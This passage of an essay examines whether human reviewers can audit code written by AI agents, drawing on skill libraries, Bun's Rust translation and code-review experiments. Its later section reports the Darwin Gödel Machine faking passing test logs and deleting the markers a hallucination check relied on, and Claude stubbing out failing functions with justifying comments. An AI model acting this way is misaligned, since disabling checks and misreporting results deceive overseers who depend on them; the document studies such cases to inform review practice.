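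A reviewer of a mixed skill should therefore treat its scripts and instructions differently. A script that makes no model calls can be read as code, but the instructions are a prompt, and their effect depends on the model and the rest of its context. The instructions may also decide whether the script runs and with what inputs, so the skill can be flawed even if the script is sound. A reviewer can't assume that the notes have little effect. In *SEAR*, Claude Opus wrote programs with an inherited library, and 83 to 93% of them used names that came from the accompanying notes and didn't appear in matching programs written without the library.

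### When a fixed set of functions limits the agent

If an agent can act only through a fixed set of functions, auditing those functions shows the limits of what it can do, whatever the model outputs. The auditor doesn't have to predict when the model will call them.

The reasoning is by induction. If a property such as "the agent has not damaged any house in the village" holds at the start, and every function preserves it in any situation and with any inputs, then it holds after one call, therefore after two, and so on for any number of calls in any order. If no function, including `clearArea`, can alter blocks inside the village boundary, the agent cannot damage the houses even if the model is confused or malicious.

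Reviewing the commands an agent can use takes far less work than reviewing every sequence in which it could use them. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) presents MINDcraft, a Minecraft system in which a model chooses from 47 ready-made commands. One of them, `!givePlayer`, finds a named player, walks over and drops a chosen number of items. The paper's tasks take more than 20 steps on average. Even if no command took any inputs, there would be over 10³³ possible sequences of 20 commands. A person could examine all 47 commands but not all of those sequences.

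MINDcraft also has an option, off by default, that lets the model write and run its own JavaScript. The model is limited to the 47 commands only while this option is off.

Voyager never satisfies the condition. GPT-4 writes JavaScript in every round, and the prompt tells it to collect blocks with `mineBlock` and not to call `bot.dig`, the lower-level operation that removes a block. But `bot.dig` is still available, and a program that called it would bypass any check for villages that the researchers added to `mineBlock`. *Orak* (2025), which tests models on a range of video games, kept this arrangement for Minecraft and describes the ready-made operations as a way to guide the model towards code that works. A call to a function that doesn't exist only produces an error, so Voyager is limited to what Mineflayer and the surrounding JavaScript system can do, but this is far more than the skill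 library contains.

Taking away an agent's ability to write code isn't always enough. A function that runs any command it receives as text still lets the agent write code. Functions that seem acceptable on their own can also do harm in combination, as when one reads a private file and another sends a message. The induction would expose this, because the function that sends messages doesn't preserve the property "private data stays private" once the agent has read the file. An auditor who only checked whether each function looked reasonable could miss it.

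Messages are also difficult to audit, because a reviewer can verify where a function sends text but not what the text will persuade somebody to do. MINDcraft's agents can start conversations with each other, so an agent that couldn't damage a house itself might persuade another agent to knock it down. The limit also fails if the agent can edit the functions meant to confine it, as agents that rewrite their own source code may be able to do.

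An agent can keep writing new skills without breaking the limit if those skills can only call the audited functions. Each new skill is then a sequence of permitted calls, so the induction covers it even if nobody has read it. For Voyager, that would mean running GPT-4's programs in an environment where they couldn't reach `bot.dig` or the rest of the lower-level interface. The auditor would need to check the permitted functions and whatever enforces the restriction, but wouldn't need to read the growing library to verify that one property. The agent could still waste its materials or cut down a forest that somebody wanted to keep, unless the auditor had also ruled those out.

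## The amount of code and the time it takes to read

Premise 3 is that reviewers have time to read enough of the agent's code. Suppose an agent writes *w* lines an hour and *n* reviewers each read *v* lines an hour. Then *r*, the share of the code that the reviewers read, is at most *nv*/*w*, or 1 if they read faster than the agent writes. If the agent is faster, the amount of unread code grows for as long as the agent keeps working.

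Much of the research on reading speed predates the models that now write the code. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which members of a small team studied code separately and then met to go through it together. The often-cited figure of about 200 lines an hour comes from Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which analysed records from courses in which programmers logged their own time and defects. It found that individual reviews were effective at 200 lines an hour or slower, though even at that pace they caught only somewhat more than half of the defects in code.

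That speed allows 18 seconds per line. It may be too fast for agent-written code, because the programmers on those courses were reviewing their own short exercises. On the other hand, much generated code is repetitive, and modern editors make it easy to jump from a call to the function's definition. The estimates below assume one person reading 200 lines an hour. An inspection team of four working at the same speed would need four times as many person-hours.

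### Four days or two years

A person can read a small skill library in full. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a Minecraft agent with 40 primitive skills, such as cooking or planting a given item, and 183 compositional skills that combine them. If we assume the 223 skills average 30 lines, the library has about 6,700 lines and would take 33 hours to read, or four working days. At 15 lines per skill it would take two days, and at 60 lines a little over eight.

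Odyssey's language model chooses a stored skill and runs it, whereas GPT-4 in Voyager writes a new program in every round. After those four days, the reader would therefore have seen every skill that Odyssey can use, though not when it will use each one. A library of this size can also be useful. In all 120 test runs, Odyssey's skills obtained a diamond within 15 minutes. But Liu and colleagues wrote 22 of the primitive skills and took the other 18 from Voyager, so the example shows how much code a capable Minecraft agent needs, not how quickly an agent can produce it.

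The rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how quickly AI can produce a large amount of code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is reporting on his own employer's model.

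Bun is mostly a product for other people, but since June 2026 Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version, which Claude wrote.

| Code | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | One full-time reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey's library, assuming 30 lines per skill | 6,690 | 33 | 4 days |
| Bun's original Zig code | 535,496 | 2,677 | 1.5 years |
| Bun's Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 3,900 | 2.2 years |
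| All lines added in the translation | 1,009,272 | 5,046 | 2.8 years |

The last column assumes 1,800 working hours a year, all spent reading. The July figure is the better guide to how much code a reader would have to read, because a count of added lines can include comments, blank lines and files that aren't program code.

The translation added an average of about 3,800 lines an hour over the 11 days. One person reading day and night could have read 5% of that. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 390 people to read the code as fast as it was written.

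Reviewers can read the code from a one-off project after it is finished, and a team of 20 could get through 780,000 lines in about five weeks. But reading the Rust code in full would take 3,900 hours of work. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, which is roughly 5,400 hours. Reading every line would take more than 70% of that time, and so use up most of the labour that the model had saved.

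Sumner didn't read every line. He read a lot of the code next to the Zig original, watched the output for problems, and relied on other copies of Claude and a large set of tests for the rest. Comparing a translation with its original should be faster than reading unfamiliar code, because the reader already knows what each part is for. But the reader can miss bugs, because code can look the same in two languages and behave differently. Sumner says that most of the translation's 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) came from such code.

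One of the bugs came from a difference in how Zig and Rust handle assertions, which are checks that a program makes on itself. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from the released version, along with everything in its brackets. One of these checks contained a call that adds a file to a list used for refreshing web pages during development. The call worked in the developers' version but was missing from the released one. The Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, so someone comparing them would have little reason to look closer.

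### What happened when one company doubled its output

Most organisations will meet this problem more gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

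The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Pull requests also got larger, so the number of lines changed per developer each month rose even faster, from 5,246 to 12,505.

At 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly changes would have taken 26 hours before the target and 63 hours in April 2026. If each developer read one colleague's changes, reading would have risen from 16% to 39% of a 160-hour month. These figures overstate the reading needed, because some changed lines are deletions or are in automatically generated files, but they show why the company could not simply ask people to read more.

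The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

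Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written changes less attention than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review and spent about 20% longer in it. The slowest tenth of changes that got a written comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through that kind of review.

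### What flat revert rates show

Merge rates and revert rates at the company both stayed roughly level. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it broke something. If thinner review had let through many more changes that failed quickly and obviously, the revert rate would probably have risen, so the level rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about unnoticed flaws, because people revert a change only after they notice a problem. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 changes visibly break something and are reverted, and another 10 contain a flaw that does no visible harm for a year. If less careful review raises the second number to 30, the revert rate stays at 1%. A function that leaks private data under rare conditions can likewise remain in place because nobody has noticed the leak. People are also less likely to notice such flaws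 when they read less of the code.

The revert rate also misses bad changes that developers repair with another change. At this company, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with heavy AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of which bug each fix addressed, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. But they found that developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a fix than with a new feature, which suggests that those developers were busier in general. Even with a flat revert rate, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times because developers made more changes.

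The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no spending limit. Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds that human review generally declines as signs of automation increase. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the paper's most automated group, the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% when counting only continuously active projects. The group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

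*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In its sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or the author.

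The pressure on reviewers is probably greatest at the companies that build the models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how much of that code anyone read. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much code by hand as before, an 80% share would mean five times as much to review, but the increase is smaller if they now write less.

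### What a sample can find

When reviewers can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Suppose they read 10% of the files and catch 60% of the flaws in what they read. The chance of catching a flaw that occurs in one place is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. If the same flaw occurs independently in *k* files, the chance of catching at least one instance is 1 − 0.94ᵏ.

| Files containing the flaw | Chance of catching it at least once |
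|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

Sampling is much better at finding what an agent does repeatedly than what it does only once, because a reviewer who catches one instance can often find the others by searching. This is useful because one model working from one set of instructions is likely to repeat its mistakes.

When Sumner asked Claude to get all the new code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner noticed the pattern from his partial reading and added a rule that the AI reviewers should reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

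A flaw in a single line of the translation got through. The line set a number to 64 where the original code had used up to 2,048, which cut the limit on stored long file names from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. According to a comment right above the number, it was a stand-in for a value that a later stage of the work would supply. A careful reader could have asked whether that stage had happened, but the comment was one line among hundreds of thousands.

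The figures in the table apply only if the reviewer has an independent chance of finding each instance. If all 50 instances are in one file, the chance of finding any of them is close to the chance of finding a flaw that occurs only once, because the reviewer can find them only if that file is in the sample. Some reviewers may also lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw. If six in ten reviewers always recognise it and the rest never do, a randomly chosen reviewer has about a 60% chance of finding it when it is in 50 files, instead of 95%.

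Finding no flaws in a sample gives only rough assurance. A reviewer who catches 60% of flawed functions has to read about 500 randomly chosen functions and flag none of them to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a large library's functions are flawed. At 30 lines each, that takes 75 hours. Even then, a library of 100,000 functions could still contain almost a thousand flawed ones.

### Reading the riskiest code first

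Reviewers can catch more hazards than they would by reading a random sample if they have some idea where the hazards are. Suppose that 100 of a library's 1,000 functions can delete files or use the network, that those 100 contain 80% of the hazards, and that reviewers catch 60% of the hazards in the code they read. Reading those 100 functions would catch 48% of the library's hazards (0.8 × 0.6). Reading a random 100 of the same length would take as long but catch only 6% on average (0.1 × 0.6).

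Some programming languages make this selection easy. Rust's compiler enforces rules that prevent many common memory errors, and programmers must put code that needs an exemption inside a block marked `unsafe`. Sumner counts about 27,000 lines inside such blocks, or roughly 4% of Bun's Rust code. Reading only those lines would take 135 hours instead of 3,900. The Zig version had no equivalent word for reviewers to search for.

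The 135-hour figure is an underestimate, because a reviewer often has to read the surrounding code to judge whether a marked line is correct. The `unsafe` label also covers only one kind of danger. A line that deletes a customer's files needs no `unsafe` block, and neither did the vanished call inside `debug_assert!`. For an agent's skill library, more useful categories would be functions that spend money, change permissions, send messages or run commands. A reviewer would have to find these by searching for the operations involved.

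A risk ranking rests on assumptions that may be wrong, and anyone who knows the ranking can hide a flaw in the code that nobody reads. If reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample of the low-risk code, they may discover that they ranked it wrongly. He et al. recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The company they studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of review.

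### Reading a skill once and using it many times

One reading of a skill library can cover many uses, which is an advantage over most generated code. Odyssey's `mineDiamond` skill involves 13 nested skills in all. If the agent has no iron pickaxe, for instance, it runs `craftIronPickaxe` first. At the assumed 30 lines each, the 13 skills take about two hours to read, whether the agent mines one diamond or a hundred. If the agent wrote equivalent code from scratch for each of a hundred diamonds, the reviewer would have to read 39,000 lines, which would take 195 hours.

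The saving depends on the agent reusing what it stores, which LEGO-Prover almost never did. It also lasts only until someone changes the code, and the skills that Huang and colleagues studied each had about nine saved changes. Reading only the changed lines isn't always enough. A change to `craftIronPickaxe` can alter what `mineDiamond` does even if `mineDiamond` itself is unchanged, so the reviewer also has to look at the skills that call the changed one.

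Reuse also changes which flaws a random sample is likely to find. If an agent copies the same faulty lines into 50 files, the sample has a 95% chance of catching the fault. If the agent instead puts those lines in one shared function that 50 skills call, the fault does just as much damage but occurs in only one file, and the chance falls to 6%. Reviewers of a skill library should therefore start with the functions that the most skills depend on, which a program can list in seconds.

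## Finding accidental flaws by reading

Premise 4 is that once reviewers have picked the right function to read, they notice accidental flaws in it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put a common mistake into a short piece of code, ask programmers to review it, and count how many report the mistake. The main experiments of this kind used code written by people, so they show how well reading works without the added complications of AI authorship.

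### Two experiments with planted mistakes

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of them, 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

Each participant saw one of two versions. The first pastes an employee ID from outside the program into a database query, so someone who enters a fragment of query language instead of an ID can make the database return records it should withhold. This textbook flaw is called SQL injection. The second version accepts a number without checking its range, so a user can benefit by entering a negative number, much as a request for minus five days of leave might add five days to the balance. The same kind of input check prevents both flaws.

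Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 reported the SQL injection (65%). Of the 66 who reviewed the second, 14 reported the unchecked number (21%). Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the injection, and another 7 found the unchecked number. The other 45 people who had the second version never found its flaw, even after being told that there was one.

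In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start what to look for. The 150 participants reviewed a 160-line code change that registers users of a web service and contains two flaws. When a database error occurs, the program writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protects stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly. One group received ordinary instructions, and the researchers asked the others to look for security problems. Two of those groups also had a checklist, one with 22 general questions and the other with 7 questions chosen to suit this change.

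| Flaw | Ordinary review | Security focus | Focus and general checklist | Focus and tailored checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper describes this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5, which is still a very large effect for a brief instruction.

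The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included questions that pointed to the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of 20 percentage points on a single flaw, so checklists may still help. The results suggest that most of the benefit came from the request itself.

### What reviewers look for

The participants' explanations fit this. Those who were given ordinary instructions and missed the password in the log most often said they had concentrated on something other than security. One had been thinking about structure and readability. The only person given ordinary instructions who found it worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs. Three people who missed the MD5 problem thought finding it wasn't their job, and one of them assumed somebody else would assess security separately.

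Asking reviewers to look for security problems doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Most of those who were asked and still missed MD5 said they didn't know enough. People who spent longer on the review were significantly more likely to find the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to object to MD5. This makes sense because a patient reader can work out from the code that a password ends up in the log, but the code doesn't show that attackers have broken MD5.

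A narrow focus may also make reviewers miss other flaws. The holiday program in the 2021 experiment also contained an ordinary bug that affected an unusual case. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found it. Nobody who had missed it found it in the second review, after the warning about a vulnerability. These people had already read the code once, so the warning may not be the reason. But someone who reviews an agent's library only for security could easily overlook a function that corrupts data.

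In these results, the detection rate *d* in the formula *b* × *r* × *d* was 3%, 21%, 21% or 65% for a single reader with ordinary instructions. It varied with the flaw, so one overall figure for how well people review code would mean little.

More reviewers would help. If they are drawn at random from a population like the participants, work separately and are asked to look for security problems, it takes eight to have a 99% chance that at least one reports the password in the log. If they aren't asked, it takes about 150. The estimate of 150 is very rough because it rests on one success in 33, but even an optimistic reading of the data gives almost 30. Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Edmundson and colleagues, which similarly concluded that manual review can be impractical because several people have to inspect each piece of code to find a vulnerability.

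Choosing reviewers carefully is probably cheaper. Two security engineers who piloted the 2022 experiment each found both flaws, but only about 36% of the participants with a security focus did. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment, but people who said they actively think about vulnerabilities when they write code did better at finding both the input flaws and the password in the log.

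These were volunteers who reviewed a small, self-contained change and knew researchers would look at their answers. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 150 supplied usable results, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average. But reviewers at work know their own project and can ask the author questions.

### Reviews that missed security flaws in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studied real reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, where reviewers have to approve every change. It compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which the reviewers approved a change that contained one.

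These numbers don't give a detection rate. Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 security-related words and checking the results by hand. They found the failures by taking security bugs that developers later fixed and tracing them to the changes that had introduced them. Neither method finds every case, and nobody knows what share each one found. Comparing the two groups can still show how successful reviews differ from failed ones.

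Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories, and this was the strongest predictor. They were more likely to catch one when the change fixed an earlier bug, when the review took longer, and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which is a reason not to assume that every additional reviewer reads independently.

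Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss flaws, which Paul and colleagues call surprising. This seems to conflict with the 2021 experiment, in which more frequent reviewers did better. The results may differ because everyone in the experiment read the same code, while experienced reviewers at Chromium OS may be given the hardest changes or have less time for each.

An agent's skill library lacks some of these advantages. A reviewer can't build a working relationship with the author in the same way if the author is a model that the developer replaces every few months. A change to one shared function can also affect skills throughout the library.

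### Why a model's mistakes might be harder to see

Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that flaws in AI-written code are harder to spot than human mistakes. People make mistakes through slips, memory lapses, overconfidence and rules applied in the wrong place, among other ways, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot the result. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so even its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. Reviewers of AI-written code also lose the proof of understanding that comes from getting their own change to work.

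He adds that people are prone to automation bias, trusting an automated system too much and checking less for themselves. A reviewer may therefore accept something wrong that the system proposed, such as a duplicated routine, or miss something it left out, such as error-handling code. He expects junior programmers to be most at risk, because people who lack a skill often cannot judge how well they are doing. His evidence comes from psychology and from studies of automation in other fields, and he applies it to code by analogy.

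The argument combines two claims that need different tests. The first is that reviewers are less careful when they believe a machine wrote the code, and the second is that a model's mistakes are harder to see, whatever the reviewer believes.

Considerable evidence counts against the first claim. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code, and scanned them just as thoroughly as unlabelled ones. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the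 participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

Developers also say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. When some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), asked about eight types of change that had passed their automated tests. For every type, respondents were less willing to accept the change without further explanation if AI had written it. The question about AI always came second, which may have exaggerated the difference.

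Reviewers' decisions are stronger evidence of their standards than what they say about them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So although many reviewers say they would block a change they are unsure about, difficult code seems to make at least some of them more likely to approve.

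None of this settles the second claim, that a model's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's. An experiment that changes only the label can't test this, because the code stays the same. The closest evidence is still Kaufman and Murali's finding that programmers recognised only 49% of incorrect model-written assertions, but they had no matching set of incorrect assertions written by people. A direct test would give reviewers naturally occurring mistakes by people and by models, matched for type and size, without revealing who wrote what.

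### When the user is the only reviewer

Often the only person who examines an agent's work is the developer who asked for it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request instead of from a secure record of who had logged in, so anyone could have changed somebody else's profile by altering the request. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it identified a risk of attacks that overload the server. The other 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

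Two out of 14 is about the same rate as in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues when nobody mentioned security. The samples and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but in both cases most people didn't look for a kind of flaw that nobody had asked about.

It is less clear that AI assistance makes people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found widespread overconfidence with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Participants knew that the researchers would evaluate the security of their code. Nobody in either group wrote fully secure code, yet most were confident in what they had written. Slightly fewer people in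 the Copilot group recognised that their code was insecure, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People may be poor judges of the security of code they have just finished, whether or not an AI helped them write it.

### How common the flaws are

The number of flaws that get past a reviewer also depends on how many the code contains. Published rates for AI-written code vary widely, partly because researchers counted different things. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early study in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by Copilot were vulnerable. That study used 89 scenarios built around the most dangerous known weaknesses, so the rate for ordinary programming should be lower. The paper also cites a study of Copilot's code in public projects, which found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets.

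*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of samples from AI models failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better than older ones. It also cites an analysis of 7,703 files that developers of public projects attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the Python files contained at least one detectable weakness. A rate per file isn't comparable with a rate per snippet or per test scenario, and automated scanners report some weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Much of the code also came from models that developers have since replaced, so these figures are poor estimates for agents in late 2026.

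Comparisons with human programmers are less common. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and it more often contained unused elements and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk vulnerabilities. Such code could mislead a reviewer who takes simplicity as a sign of safety, although simpler code should also be easier to check. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that many security studies of AI-written code have no matched human baseline, so a high vulnerability rate doesn't by itself show that a model is worse than a person.

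Suppose an agent writes 1,000 files and 121 of them contain one flaw each, in line with the 12.1% figure. A reviewer without a security focus would find about 15 of the flaws and miss 106, given the 12% detection rate in the 2022 experiment. A reviewer told to look for security problems would find 54%, or about 65, and miss 56. These rough estimates assume that the flaws are about as hard to find as MD5 and the password in the log, which may not be true.

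Preventing flaws may be more efficient than finding them. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts*, Deng and colleagues ran coding agents 360 times with different models, scaffolds and user prompts, and found that small changes to the prompt were the most effective way to reduce vulnerabilities. Mentioning security therefore seems to help the model that writes the code as well as the person who reads it.

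### Code that defeats the check

An agent that keeps whatever scores well may also keep code that games the score. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had noticed that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool calls when its input was very long. For example, instead of running a set of tests, it wrote a fake command and fake results in which every test passed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that this false log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested when they weren't.

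The researchers used the system to try to solve this problem. Its program added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. A separate check searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks and could score up to 2 points, the second only if the check found no imitated calls. The researchers hid the check's code from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

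Over 150 rounds, the system produced two promising versions. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and made real progress, for instance by deleting reports of tool use from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that recorded the markers. The check could then no longer detect invented calls, so the agent could keep inventing them without losing points.

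Zhang and colleagues report the problem in an appendix and print the code change, but they don't describe what first made them suspicious. Sakana AI says the researchers caught the behaviour quickly because the system records every change, and calls this case "easily detected". Readable code succeeded here because the researchers could see exactly which lines had defeated the check. That would have been much harder if the agent had learned the same trick through changes to its weights.

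Someone who knows how the scoring works can easily recognise the change. It deletes four lines containing the markers' names and adds others that store the same information under different names. A comment reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". To a reviewer who had only the agent's code, this would probably look like ordinary tidying, because the check that relied on the markers was stored elsewhere. The reviewer would also need to know that the agent had been told to leave the markers alone in order to tell a violation from a harmless change of format.

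The perfect score may also have helped, because people are likely to look more closely when an agent solves a hard problem after two modifications. A version that removed only some of the markers and scored 1.5 might have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues say they monitored code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they don't say how many changes anyone read or whether they tested their ability to spot such tricks. The case shows that reading can expose code that games a score, but not how often it does.

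Sumner similarly discovered the empty placeholders that Claude had left in Bun. In both cases the evidence was visible to somebody who knew what the code was supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues also found that their system gamed the score more often when it could see the check's code. Hiding a check from the agent is therefore sensible, but the reviewer needs to see it.

### Which flaws reading finds

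Paul and colleagues sorted the flaws in Chromium OS by type, and the differences are striking. The table gives eight of their fifteen categories.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Parallel processes interfering with each other | 73 | 10 | 88% |
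| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Exposing a resource to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

The rows of the last column can be compared if the two search methods covered all types of flaw equally well, even though the column isn't a detection rate, for the reason given earlier. On that assumption, the ratio of caught to missed flaws is about 370 times higher for failing to release a resource than for using one after its release. The counts are small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (about 80 to 1,700), but even its lower end is a large difference.

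The search methods probably didn't cover all types of flaw equally. A reviewer who warns about a "race" or a "leak" uses one of the 105 search words, but a reviewer who asks what happens if a number is negative may not use any of them, so the table could understate how often reviewers catch unchecked input. The general pattern for input is probably still right, because only 21% of participants in the 2021 experiment found the unchecked number.

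Paul and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by how much code a reviewer has to understand. Failing to release a resource is often visible within a few lines, such as when code opens a file and never closes it. Using a resource after its release can involve two distant parts of a program, each of which looks correct alone. Interference between parallel processes fits this explanation less well. Reviewers often caught it, even though finding it usually requires thinking about several parts of a program at once. Perhaps developers of operating systems have learned to look for it.

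The fault in `craftWoodenPlanks`, a skill in the Voyager agent's library, is relatively easy to find because the outdated inventory check is within about a dozen lines of the line that relies on it. It would be much harder to find if one skill checked the inventory and another, written weeks later, used the result. Agents that build new skills out of old ones are likely to produce faults that span several skills in this way.

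The results from Chromium OS suggest that missing code is easier to notice when the surrounding code gives the reader a reason to look for it. This is more precise than the common assumption that something wrong in the code is easier to see than something missing from it. A file that the program never closes is an example of missing code, but the line that opens the file prompts the reader to look for one that closes it. A missing permission check often leaves no such clue. The imagined function `clearArea`, which removes every block near the character, works exactly as written, and nothing in it indicates that it should first look for houses. The developer who caught the flaw in the profile page had to ask who should be allowed to make the change, without any prompt from the code.

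The 2021 experiment shows the same thing with two flaws, both caused by a missing input check. The version with the SQL injection flaw also built a query by joining pieces of text, which experienced programmers have learned to distrust, and three times as many people found that flaw as found the other. A reviewer of agent-written code can make up for the lack of such cues by first listing what must never happen, such as damage to a house, and then checking each function for what prevents it.

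Some flaws depend on facts that aren't in the code. A reader can find a logic error by comparing one line with another, but to see that MD5 is unsafe, they have to know what attackers can do, and to see that `craftAcaciaAxe` fails, they have to know which items exist in Minecraft. Models make mistakes like the second one in ordinary programming too. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) reviews studies in which models wrote plausible calls to functions or libraries that don't exist, and warns that basic tests may miss them. A test exposes such a call only if it runs that line. Running the line wouldn't expose the MD5 flaw, because the code works and stores the password as its author intended.

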